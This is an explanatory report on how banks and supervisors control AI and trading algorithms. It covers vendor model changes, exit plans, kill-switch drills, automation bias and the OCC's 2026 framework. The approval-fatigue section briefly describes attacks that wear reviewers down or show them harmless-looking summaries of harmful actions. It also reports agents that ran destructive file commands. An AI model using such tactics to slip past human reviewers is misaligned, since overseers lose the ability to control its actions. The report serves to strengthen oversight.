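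Even designation would not solve every problem with a model, because UK oversight covers only the resilience of the services that suppliers provide to financial firms, according to the notes to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). This suits a cloud service, which typically fails by stopping. An AI model can keep running but give worse answers, and it is less clear how far a regime designed for disruption would cover that.

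### One model behind two services

Suppose a bank pays an AI company for access to one general-purpose model and uses it for two jobs. The first is a customer service assistant that holds 12,000 conversations a day. The second is fraud screening, in which the bank's own software flags 4,000 suspicious payments a day and the model reads the details of each one and recommends holding or releasing it. The model normally recommends holding 400. The bank's ten fraud analysts review these, and each analyst can check 50 payments a day. The model runs on the AI company's servers, and the bank's software sends it requests over the internet.

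| Action | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Stop sending requests to the model | The bank |
| Stop the fraud checks but keep the assistant, or the reverse | The bank, if it built separate switches |
| Let the assistant answer questions but not change addresses or issue refunds | The bank, if its own software carries out these actions |
| Change the instructions sent with each request | The bank |
| Stay on a particular version of the model | The bank, for as long as the supplier offers that version |
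| Retrain the model or repair a flaw in it | Only the supplier |
| Decide when a version retires | Only the supplier, within the limits of the contract |
| Restore the service after the supplier's servers fail | Only the supplier |

The bank can therefore meet ESMA's standard for stopping quite easily, because it owns the software that sends requests to the model. One of its engineers can turn off the requests at any hour without asking anyone. The AI company may also be able to stop the model for everyone, but the bank does not need it to do so.

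Now suppose the AI company replaces the model with a new version that recommends holding 200 payments a day instead of 400. The analysts are pleased to have less work and fewer angry customers to call, but the lower number does not show whether the model has improved. To find out, the bank runs both versions on 1,000 old suspicious payments, of which 100 turned out to be fraudulent.

| | Old version | New version |
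|---|---|---|
| Payments held | 100 | 50 |
| Frauds caught | 70 | 45 |
| Honest payments held by mistake | 30 | 5 |
| Frauds missed | 30 | 55 |

The new version misses nearly twice as many frauds, which would mean 220 a day instead of 120 if the daily payments resemble the old ones. The supplier could still reasonably call it more accurate, since 90% of the payments it holds are fraudulent, compared with 70% before. The bank can go back to the old version if the supplier still offers it, or instruct the new version to hold payments on weaker evidence and test it again. If neither works, the bank has to choose between a worse filter and no model. With notice, the bank could compare the versions before the switch. Without notice, it would have to run the old payments through the model regularly to catch the change, and it should already have saved the old version's answers.

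If the supplier retires the old version, the bank's options depend mostly on how much notice it gets. With 60 days' notice and a 90-day validation process, the bank would spend 30 days either using a model its validators had not approved or doing without one. It could avoid this by negotiating a longer notice period or preparing a second model in advance.

A sudden withdrawal is harder to manage. The supplier might go bankrupt, suffer a long outage or cut off the bank in a dispute. All 4,000 suspicious payments would then go to analysts who can check 500 a day. The bank could hold the other 3,500, which would anger many honest customers, or release them, which would let many frauds through. A simple rule, such as checking only large payments to new recipients, would work better, even though it would miss frauds that the model would have caught.

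The assistant is off too. If a conversation takes ten minutes and an employee can spend six hours a day talking to customers, each employee can handle 36 conversations a day. The bank would need about 333 people to replace the assistant. If it kept 80, they could handle 2,880 conversations a day, or 24% of the usual number. If the bank holds the 3,500 unchecked payments and half of the affected customers get in touch, they would take up 1,750 of those 2,880 conversations.

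A bank that tested each fallback separately could miss this, because each plan assumes the other service is working. The two plans may also rely on the same employees. The DORA check on how much a bank already depends on one supplier is therefore useful when the bank gives a second job to a model it already uses, even if each job looks manageable by itself.

### Whether banks can use their exit rights

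Many banks seem to treat the right to end a contract as an exit plan. According to Copla, a compliance company quoted in RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*, most financial institutions believe they satisfy DORA's exit rules once a contract contains termination rights and a notice period. Copla argues that a bank may be free to end a contract and still depend on the service. Copla sells help with these rules, so it has an interest in finding the problem widespread. But its view is broadly consistent with the UK survey, in which, according to Wraight, 40% of respondents rated their dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to within one to three years.

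Suppliers also have little reason to make leaving easy. An AI company with many thousands of customers gains almost nothing by keeping an old version running for one bank, and a small bank has little bargaining power. The more tasks a bank gives the model, the more instructions, thresholds and staff habits it would have to rework to switch to another.

Under DORA, a bank must have a tested exit plan, so a bank that has only a termination clause is breaking the rules. The US agencies acknowledged in 2023 that a bank may have limited negotiating power. They suggested that it assess the risks the contract leaves and decide whether to accept them. If it can't accept them, it could find another supplier, do the work itself or negotiate jointly with other banks. In effect, a bank that cannot get usable exit rights should not rely on that supplier for work that must not be interrupted.

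This advice is sound for one bank choosing among several suppliers, but less helpful if all the leading AI companies offer similar terms. A bank must then accept those terms or go without the best models while its competitors use them. Common requirements would work better in that case than separate negotiations. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which followed discussions with firms in late 2025, raised the idea of minimum standards for companies that supply AI to the financial sector. If those standards included a fixed notice period for new versions and continued access to old ones, every bank would get terms that few could negotiate alone.

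Supervisors could also make their own demands more realistic. DORA requires banks to be able to remove a model without disrupting their business, but hardly any bank could do this with a model that handles 12,000 conversations a day. A bank that has to promise it may write a plan that nobody believes. The British approach of setting a limit on disruption in advance seems more honest. If 80 employees took 2,880 of the 12,000 daily conversations, starting with stolen cards and locked accounts, many customers would be left waiting. But the bank could test this plan one morning, and the person with the power to switch off the model would know the consequences of doing so.

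## How supervisors test whether an intervention would work

The bank's policy allows the head of model risk to suspend the credit model at any hour. Examiners want to know whether she could actually do so on a Sunday if she needed to. They can ask for several kinds of evidence, but the easiest kinds to collect are usually the weakest.

### From documents to drills

Policies and role descriptions show that the bank has decided who holds the power to stop a system. Examiners can compare these documents with each other and with the current staff list, because policies often name people who have left. But a bank can easily write a good policy without giving anyone the access needed to stop the system.

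In a walk-through, examiners ask the head of model risk to describe a stop step by step. They might ask who would tell her if the population stability index passed 0.25 on a Sunday morning, which engineer she would call, what she would do if he didn't answer, and what would happen to the applications already in the queue. Vague answers quickly show that nobody has thought the stop through, but good answers are weaker evidence that it would work, because she knew the examiners were coming and had time to prepare.

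Logs of past stops and overrides are better evidence of a bank's willingness to intervene, because some of those decisions cost the bank business. If the log is empty, examiners can compare it with the record of alerts. If the model breached its limits six times last year and nobody restricted it, they can ask the bank to explain its reasoning in each case.

A drill is the best test of the technical means of stopping a system. Someone stops the system, or a copy of it, while a colleague times it. A few successful drills are weak evidence, because a procedure that fails one time in five will still pass three drills in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Practising on a copy shows staff that the software works, but not whether the right people have permissions on the live system or whether the underwriters can cope with the files that arrive afterwards.

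Change records list who altered the model, its limits or the access rights, and who approved the change. Examiners can use them to check whether the result of an old drill is still valid, because a switch that worked in March may not stop software the bank installed in June. The records can also show limits that someone loosened in an emergency and never reviewed, as happened with one of Citigroup's controls.

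Internal auditors work for the bank but not for the business line or the risk department. They have more time than examiners and can watch a drill themselves. Their reports are most useful when examiners compare several years of them to see whether the same weakness keeps returning. The reports' value depends on the auditors choosing what to audit. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Thematic assessment of Algorithmic Trading Firms' compliance with RTS 6* (2021) criticised audit teams that took direction on their plans from risk and compliance staff, whose work they were supposed to check.

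If examiners still have doubts, they can turn to outside experts. In the UK, the PRA and the FCA can order a report from a "skilled person", often a consultancy or accounting firm, on a question the regulator sets. The expert may spend weeks on one system, which examiners can seldom do. But the bank normally pays for the report, and the expert may hope to win other work from the bank later.

### The annual self-assessment of trading firms

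Article 9 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm in the EU to assess themselves every year and produce a validation report, which brings together much of this evidence. The report covers the firm's trading systems, algorithms and strategies, its governance and approvals, its business continuity plans, and its overall compliance with algorithmic trading law.

The firm's risk management function writes the report with help from technical staff and tells the compliance function about any deficiencies. If the firm has an internal audit function, it then audits the report. Senior management approves the report, and the firm must fix the deficiencies. If the report concludes that the kill switch works, an examiner can therefore ask those who wrote, audited and approved it how they each know.

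In its 2026 briefing, ESMA asks firms to go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether they comply with each relevant article. A firm that leaves out a required pre-trade limit, perhaps because it does not suit the firm's strategy, should justify the decision in the entry for that article. Omissions are easier to spot in this format than in a general essay on governance. For example, a firm that did not mention the kill function would leave a blank space under Article 12.

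Article 10 also requires stress tests. The firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. It must also show that its controls, including the kill function, work under this stress, because it is quite likely to need the kill function when its systems are overloaded.

Because the test traffic is set at double a recent peak, the test becomes easier after a quiet half-year, just when the firm may be least prepared for a crisis. A runaway algorithm could also generate far more than twice the usual traffic. The firm must keep the tests away from live trading, which protects the market if a test goes wrong but means a firm could pass every year without anyone ever having used the real switch.

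Because firms assess themselves, supervisors tend to treat the results as a starting point. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) describes a two-stage method in *Algorithmic trading* (2021). It first analysed parts of the self-assessments, then chose a limited number of firms and exchanges, examined their evidence and interviewed about five experts at each. At most firms trading with their own money, the self-assessments indicated that compliance staff could use the kill function or were in contact with someone who could. The AFM considered the exchanges' controls for halting trading adequate, but some exchanges had run into problems when trying to do so automatically. The AFM told them to test the halt in all relevant scenarios.

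### What the reviews found

After the Nordic flash crash of May 2022, ESMA and the national authorities sent questionnaires to a sample of firms. In January 2024 they launched a joint exercise on pre-trade controls (ESMA, 2024). They looked at how firms set their pre-trade limits, who monitors those limits, how they fit with credit and risk limits, and what happens when a firm outsources trading outside the EU (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA and NCAs to coordinate supervisory activities on MiFID II pre-trade controls*, 2024).

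ESMA concluded that most firms had the controls but ran them unevenly, which is too general for a firm to know what to fix, but the Finnish part of the exercise is more detailed. *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers* (Manninen, Pesonen and Åkerfeldt, 2024) describes how Finland's Financial Supervisory Authority emailed written questions to the small number of Finnish firms that had reported trading by algorithm. All of them replied that they tested their controls regularly, or at least when an algorithm changed. One then explained that it had not tested the controls since installing them, apart from the warnings built into its algorithms. The officials said they found it difficult to judge from the answers whether firms had implemented and set their controls appropriately. Checking whether €20 million is the right limit for a particular strategy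 takes much more work than using a questionnaire to establish that a limit exists.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered 10 firms of different sizes that trade with their own money. The FCA read their latest self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents, requested data and met the firms to discuss specific areas. All 10 had adequate pre-trade controls, and the self-assessments were better than in a 2018 review. But some firms' self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing and the training of compliance staff. Some lists of algorithms did not specify who was approved to operate each one, so an examiner could not tell from them whom to call.

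In 2021, Ireland's central bank found that firms lacked a formal plan for what compliance staff or traders should do after someone activated the kill switch. Most of the self-assessments also dealt poorly with the adequacy of governance, testing methods and the role of internal audit. Several weaknesses recur across the three countries.

| Weakness | Ireland, 2021 | Finland, 2024 | UK, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
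| Unclear or concentrated responsibility | Blurred roles between traders, risk and compliance | At one firm, the managing director made all decisions about the controls | Some firms had not defined who was responsible for the controls |
| Too little independent challenge | Little board involvement in setting or challenging key controls | No role for compliance at some firms, or for risk management at one | Some compliance staff knew too little to challenge trading behaviour |
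| Thin evidence of testing | Too little detail on test environments | One firm had not tested its controls since installing them | Some simulations covered too few market conditions |
| Reliance on others | On the parent group | On price limits set by brokers and exchanges | On suppliers' own simulation tests |

The supervisors seldom found that a control was missing. They more often found problems with the controls' ownership and testing, or that people outside the trading desk did not understand the controls as well as they should have. The supervisors' methods probably explain part of this pattern, because supervisors who start from documents are good at finding gaps in documents. The FCA, the AFM and the Finnish authority all describe reading documents, asking questions or holding meetings, but none describes watching someone use the kill switch.

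These reviews can still improve firms' behaviour. The FCA gave each firm individual feedback and, where appropriate, obtained attestations that the firm would make progress. But TSB's chief information officer also gave an attestation, and its reliability depended on the checks behind it.

### Whether people use the power well

A supervisor learns little about judgement from watching even a successful drill, because the drill begins when someone announces that it is time to stop the system. In a real failure, the head of model risk has to reach that conclusion herself from ambiguous signs, and research on people who oversee algorithms gives some reason to doubt that she would.

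Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, guidance and manuals. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others require human discretion or "meaningful" human oversight. Green argues that they all rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most of the evidence contradicts it.

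People who have the power to overrule an algorithm can use that power badly. One problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less. For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. People can also override a system too readily. US judges frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

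Green's second criticism is that oversight requirements make flawed algorithms look safe and allow agency leaders and suppliers to blame frontline workers who had little control over the system. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he would require them to present evidence that the proposed oversight works and submit it to public review.

His criticism applies more to overrides of single decisions than to the power to stop a system. He argues that if an algorithm is too flawed to run without frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. A bank that followed this advice would rely less on loan officers to catch individual errors and more on the head of model risk. But she would still have to judge whether the algorithm was wrong, and the studies suggest that people are not very good at this.

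### An experiment with bankers

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and a Spanish university, tested oversight on 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany who make lending and hiring decisions. They published the study in 2024 as *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

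The researchers first had 528 other people act as applicants. In the lending task, each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300 through an investment, and then chose how much to return to the lender. In the hiring task, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money based on how one of the chosen applicants had performed.

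About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they were using and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The recommendations still affected the results. Professionals deciding without AI favoured women, but this preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the discriminatory AI.

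The participants often overrode the discriminatory AI, but this did not cancel its bias. Their own preferences influenced their choices just as much with an AI as without one. Most participants would also have earned significantly more by always following the recommendations. A bank that counted these overrides might correctly conclude that its staff were exercising independent judgement, even though that judgement did not correct the AI's bias.

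The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted more guidance on when to override. Only a few euros were at stake and no real loan depended on the choices, so people might behave more carefully at work. But at work they would also face pressure from a manager and a lending target, which, judging from the interviews, could make them less willing to intervene.

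Supervisors would struggle to detect such errors in a real bank. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias in its rules on human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that it is hard to establish whether bias affected a decision without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, for example, EU law does not define a fair outcome by one statistical measure. For most rejected loan applicants, the bank never learns whether they would have repaid.

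A better model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of AI in recruitment, summarises an earlier experiment on what researchers call "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they performed worse than inexperienced recruiters. If the same is true of lending, a credit model that has worked well for three years may have the least attentive overseers when it begins to fail.

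### Fatigue from repeated approvals

Repetition is also a problem for people who must approve every action. Much of the recent evidence comes from programmers, because AI coding tools often ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. More worryingly, Hyrax reports from Anthropic's data that human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) in a test. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier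 blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline.

Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making automatic checks the default, so it had an interest in the result. Testers may also be less careful than people protecting their own files. But neither point explains well why the testers got worse as the session went on.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for fatigue in people who review code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved more of the code over time and commented on it 28% less. Commenting tended to fall most where approvals rose most. The paper considers this more consistent with habituation than with growing trust, because reviewers who trusted the agents more would still inspect the code as thoroughly. That inference is debatable, since it can be sensible to check a tool less once it has proved reliable, and the paper accepts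 that some of the decline may be rational.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later study, also found that reviewers' behaviour changed, but it did not find the expected decline in the language of their reviews. If this is right, an examiner who reads a sample of comments for signs of boredom may find none.

Approvals are also hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. If a bank's records show that a person approved all 4,000 of yesterday's payments, they don't establish that the person reviewed any of them.

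Reviewer fatigue can also be a security problem. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. The document also cites work at Google DeepMind on attacks that wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### What makes people better overseers

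One reply to Green is that many of these people worked in poor conditions, and that training, more time, incentives and better displays would help. Some experiments support this, although the improvements are partial.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports naming responsible managers, provided the bank judges them on accuracy, not on how many files they process. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported that people checked a system's advice more carefully if they had seen it fail during training. That experiment had only 24 participants, and the training did not completely remove the problem.

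Displays can help if they make people think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs on 199 participants, including one that asked them to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so a bank that chose a screen based on its loan officers' preferences might well choose a less effective one.

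Explanations alone are less promising. In some of the studies Green reviews, explanations led people to trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. He also cites evidence that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. The more hopeful experiments are consistent with this evidence because they found that errors decreased but did not disappear.

A prompt should at least show people what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A short command may look routine and still run a script that deletes everything. A loan officer has a similar problem if the screen shows a score of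 540 without showing that the model has hardly any data on people with several jobs.

Asking reviewers for fewer, larger decisions may also help. Hyrax reports that the people who approve 97% of Claude Code's individual requests reject 39% of its plans, and infers that they read the plans more carefully. They may also reject plans because they have changed their minds about what they want. Still, an underwriter can probably do more good by studying 20 doubtful applications properly than by glancing at 200.

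Whether overseers intervene also depends on the organisation around them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling overseers clearly that they may override the system, training them on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and ensuring that speed targets do not make overriding it a risk to their careers. It also mentions a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a new risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A bank therefore cannot assume that overseers will behave the same way a year after training as they did just after it.

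Banks can test whether the people overseeing an AI agent notice its mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests doing this by planting known errors in the agent's output. It also proposes rotating people between tasks, having them regularly work without AI, and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits from an approval.

Suppose a bank puts 40 deliberately wrong recommendations into its loan officers' files each month and removes them before they affect any applicant. The officers catch 10 when they have four minutes per file and 22 when they have ten. They may not catch real errors at the same rates, but examiners can learn far more from these results than from a policy stating that officers review every file carefully. The test would also provide some of the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on human oversight.

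The method works less well for the head of model risk, who may face only one serious decision in three years about whether to stop the model. The bank could instead give her realistic exercises, with incomplete data and a head of lending who argues against her. Some of the exercises should be false alarms, because otherwise she could pass by always choosing to stop the model.

### Where supervision falls short

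Supervisors see only a small part of what happens. The FCA reviewed 10 firms, and within each firm examiners can read only some of the records. Suppose a bank recorded 600 overrides last year and 30 of them were unreasonable. If examiners read 30 overrides at random, they have about a one in five chance of missing all the unreasonable ones. Sampling is even less useful for emergency stops, because a bank may have had only one or two.

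Joint supervisory exercises tend to come late. The one on pre-trade controls started 20 months after the Nordic flash crash, and ESMA published its guidance in February 2026, almost four years after the crash. Firms may have replaced many of their algorithms by then. A supervisor can move faster with a single firm, because common guidance requires evidence from many firms and agreement among national authorities.

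Confidentiality makes it harder for anyone else to check the supervisors' work. The FCA gave its detailed feedback to the firms privately, and its public review mostly refers to "some firms". There are good reasons for this, since firms may be more candid if their weaknesses stay private, and publishing the details of a broken control could invite abuse. But outsiders cannot tell how many of the ten firms had a particular weakness, or whether any of them fixed it.

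A shortage of technical staff may be the hardest constraint for supervisors to overcome. An examiner has to understand the strategy, the market and the software to judge whether a trading limit is sensible. Trading firms can usually pay people with those skills much more than a public authority can. A small team can send a questionnaire to every firm in the country but can watch drills at only a few.

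Supervisors can partly make up for this by asking for evidence that is hard to fake and easy to check, such as the timestamps from a surprise drill. ESMA expects firms to count how often each pre-trade control triggers. An examiner does not need to understand the algorithm to ask why a limit has not blocked a single order in a year, or why traders receive the same warning 50 times a day. The limit may be too loose to stop anything, and traders may have learned to dismiss the warning without reading it, as Citigroup's trader did.

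## How supervisors examine generative and agentic AI in banks

The US model guidance of April 2026 leaves out generative and agentic AI, but banks have kept adopting both. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy agents later in the year that can work for hours without human intervention. Until November, examiners had no text written for such systems, but they still asked banks about them, using existing texts on models, suppliers and consumer protection.

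### What examiners ask

Reuters reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas. These include lending, identity checks on customers, and sanctions screening, which looks for payments to people and companies the government has blacklisted. Reuters relied on three people who would not be named because the discussions are private. The Daily Record (2026) carried the story on 12 June, and the full version is in The Standard's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

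All three sources said that examiners ask about human oversight, kill switches and who has the authority to intervene, but only one said that AI comes up in every examination. Quartz attributed that last claim to all three when it retold the story, so its version overstates the evidence that AI has become a standing topic.

According to the sources, the central concern is that a system might do or see more than the bank intended. Examiners ask whether a tool can reach or infer data outside its limits. For example, a lending assistant with no access to medical records could still guess from a customer's card payments that she is being treated for cancer. An ordinary access log would show no problem because the assistant made no unauthorized access.

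Examiners want to know whether a bank's AI suppliers and their subcontractors meet the standards the bank has to meet. One source added that examiners ask about exit plans in case a supplier suffers a security breach. The bank might then have to disconnect a model that is working well, and the breach would not trigger its usual alarms, which track the model's accuracy.

Because the agencies were still only gathering information, a bank could say it had a kill switch, and examiners might record the answer without testing it. But if examiners ask the same question at successive examinations, the bank will probably prepare a better answer.

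Examinations also take up time that bank staff could spend fixing problems. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks in May. The agencies wanted to give the banks time to fix weaknesses that Anthropic's new Mythos model had exposed in their systems.

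### Do 72% of banks lack a kill switch?

Two days before the Reuters story, American Banker published *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026). The survey behind the headline included no question about whether banks have kill switches, so it does not show that most banks would lack a good answer to the examiners' question.

The figure comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), which surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April. Their institutions ranged from community banks with under $1 billion in assets to banks with more than $50 billion, and about six in ten respondents were directors, vice-presidents or top executives. The question was "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" About 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, and 34% chose kill-switch protocols. The rest chose putting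 things right for customers or preparing for attacks on the AI.

The first two groups together make up 72% of respondents, or 166 people. But everyone had to name a weakest area, even if their bank was good at all four. A bank with a well-rehearsed kill switch therefore counts towards the 72% if its other arrangements are better still, while a bank with no kill switch is left out if its employee thought customer remediation was worse. If all 230 people had answered at random, about half would have chosen one of any two given options. The share of banks without a kill switch could be higher or lower than 34%, and the respondents were individuals, some of whom may work for the same bank.

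Wolters Kluwer (2026) encouraged the misreading in its press release, which described the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The company sells compliance software and services to banks, so it gains if they feel unprepared. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, correctly reported the result as the two areas where respondents felt least prepared.

The consultancy Grant Thornton (2026) surveyed 950 executives across several industries and found that bankers were the most likely to say their AI controls were untested. The firm also has services to sell, and bankers may have a stricter idea of what counts as a test. Still, the two surveys show that many bankers are not confident in their own controls, which is a reason for examiners to ask for a drill.

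### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The OCC published its framework, Bulletin 2026-54, on 4 November 2026. The framework uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, so the term includes customer service chatbots. According to a footnote, the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers other systems.

The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars. Human controls and cybersecurity each appear twice.

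| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human in the loop and on the loop; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
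| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human in the loop and on the loop; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

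According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may write down before deployment what an agent is for, which data and systems it may use, which actions it may take, and what should prompt a person to review or suspend it. The bank may also name accountable executives and an owner for each use, and give someone the authority to approve or refuse the system at important stages of its life cycle.

The OCC says a human on the loop generally means active monitoring "with authority and practical ability to intervene", which is stricter than the everyday meaning. An analyst who watches an agent's payments but can only ask someone else to stop them would not qualify.

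Performance monitoring may cover both average results and rare events that could cause serious harm. An agent that completes 20,000 tasks a month and gets 99.9% of them right still gets 20 wrong, and one of those could be a $5 million transfer to the wrong company.

Validation is also harder, because a generative model can respond differently to the same input. The OCC suggests that banks may adjust the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to account for this variation. A validator might give an agent the same loan file 50 times. If the agent mishandles that file 2% of the time, the chance that all 50 runs look fine is still about 36% (0.98^50).

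The framework sets no expectations for banks, and they do not have to use it, even to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). So it uses "may" and "could" where a rule would use "must". The OCC intends to update the framework regularly. It disclosed that AI helped prepare the document and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

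Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to set a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk their board is willing to accept) for it. A good argument for this is that if an agent makes bad loans, the bank has a credit problem, and the head of lending should not be able to pass it to an AI department. The drawback is that nobody may add up the bank's dependence on AI across its businesses, for example when two departments rely on the same supplier's model. The OCC specifically says that it does not require banks to add this up.

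### Consequences before sophistication

The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow. Higher-consequence uses may justify less autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions could therefore face stricter controls than an advanced drafting tool.

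Suppose the simple agent pays suppliers' invoices using a few dozen rules that any programmer could read in an afternoon. One night, a mistake in a rule makes it pay every invoice twice. If it handles 300 invoices an hour, averaging $2,000 each, then after ten hours the bank has overpaid $6 million and has to ask 3,000 payees for a refund. The drafting model, by contrast, puts a made-up statistic in a memo, and an employee deletes it when she reads the draft.

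A bank could easily rank these two systems wrongly. Morrison Foerster lists factors a bank might consider when it classifies a system. The table below rates both systems on six of them, using invented scores where 3 is the most worrying.

| Factor | Invoice agent | Drafting model |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a wrong decision | 3 | 1 |
| Difficulty of reversing it | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 1 |
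| Sensitivity of the data | 1 | 3 |
| Difficulty of explaining the output | 1 | 3 |
| Reliance on an outside developer | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

The two systems have the same total score, although only the invoice agent can lose millions of dollars overnight. A committee that added up the scores would give both the same controls, and might worry more about the drafting model because nobody can fully explain how it works. Under the OCC's principle, the bank may classify systems by their potential consequences, how much agency it has given them and how much human oversight they have. The invoice agent would then rank well above the drafting model.

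The framework also defines risk tiers and gives an illustrative method for sorting systems into them, but banks do not have to adopt it. Any such ranking depends on how people actually use the system. If loan officers start pasting the drafting model's summaries into credit files without reading the originals, the model has begun to influence lending decisions, and its rating on the first factor is out of date. A material change like this is one of the occasions when a bank may reassess a system.

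The principle is less reliable for sophisticated systems, because their consequences are harder to predict. Anyone can list what the invoice agent might do wrong, because it can only pay invoices. An advanced agent with access to email, files and a web browser may cause harm in ways that the people rating it never considered. Sophistication therefore still matters somewhat, but the breadth of an agent's permissions is probably a better guide than its intelligence. The OCC includes the scope of permissions among the factors.

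### Stopping an agent in the middle of its work

For more consequential or autonomous systems, the OCC suggests that a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system, keep the business running, recover, and correct any resulting problems. An AI agent that collects debts shows why these are separate steps. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 35% of respondents named collections as the function where AI creates the greatest risk of customer harm or regulatory exposure, more than named any other function.

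Suppose the agent writes to borrowers who are behind on their loans and offers them payment plans. After a software update, it misreads some accounts, and 4% of the 500 messages it sends each hour go to people who have already paid. If the bank compares messages with account balances once a day, as many as 480 wrong messages could go out before the bank finds the problem. If it compares them every hour, it would find the problem after about 20.

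An engineer could contain the failure by removing the agent's permission to send messages while still letting it read accounts. This is quick and does little damage if the alarm is false. Suspending the agent is more complicated, because it may have promised a borrower a payment plan without yet recording it. If the bank simply switches it off, the borrower will think she has an agreement while the bank's records show her in default. Staff therefore have to review the unfinished cases and take over the urgent ones. Before restarting the agent, the bank also has to correct the wrong messages and remedy any harm they caused.

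Wolters Kluwer recommends placing human checks inside such a process, at the points where the agent decides whom to contact or what to offer, not only at the end. This would help because a person reviewing a monthly report on money collected might see nothing odd. But checking each of 500 messages an hour would soon cause the approval fatigue seen among programmers, so the bank would have to choose a few decisions for a person to review.

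The OCC's resilience component also covers agents that do not belong to the bank. A customer might use an AI assistant to log into her account and move money between savings products. If the assistant malfunctions, the bank cannot switch it off. The bank can block the assistant's access or require the customer to confirm each transfer herself, but only if it can tell the two apart.

### Approaches outside the United States

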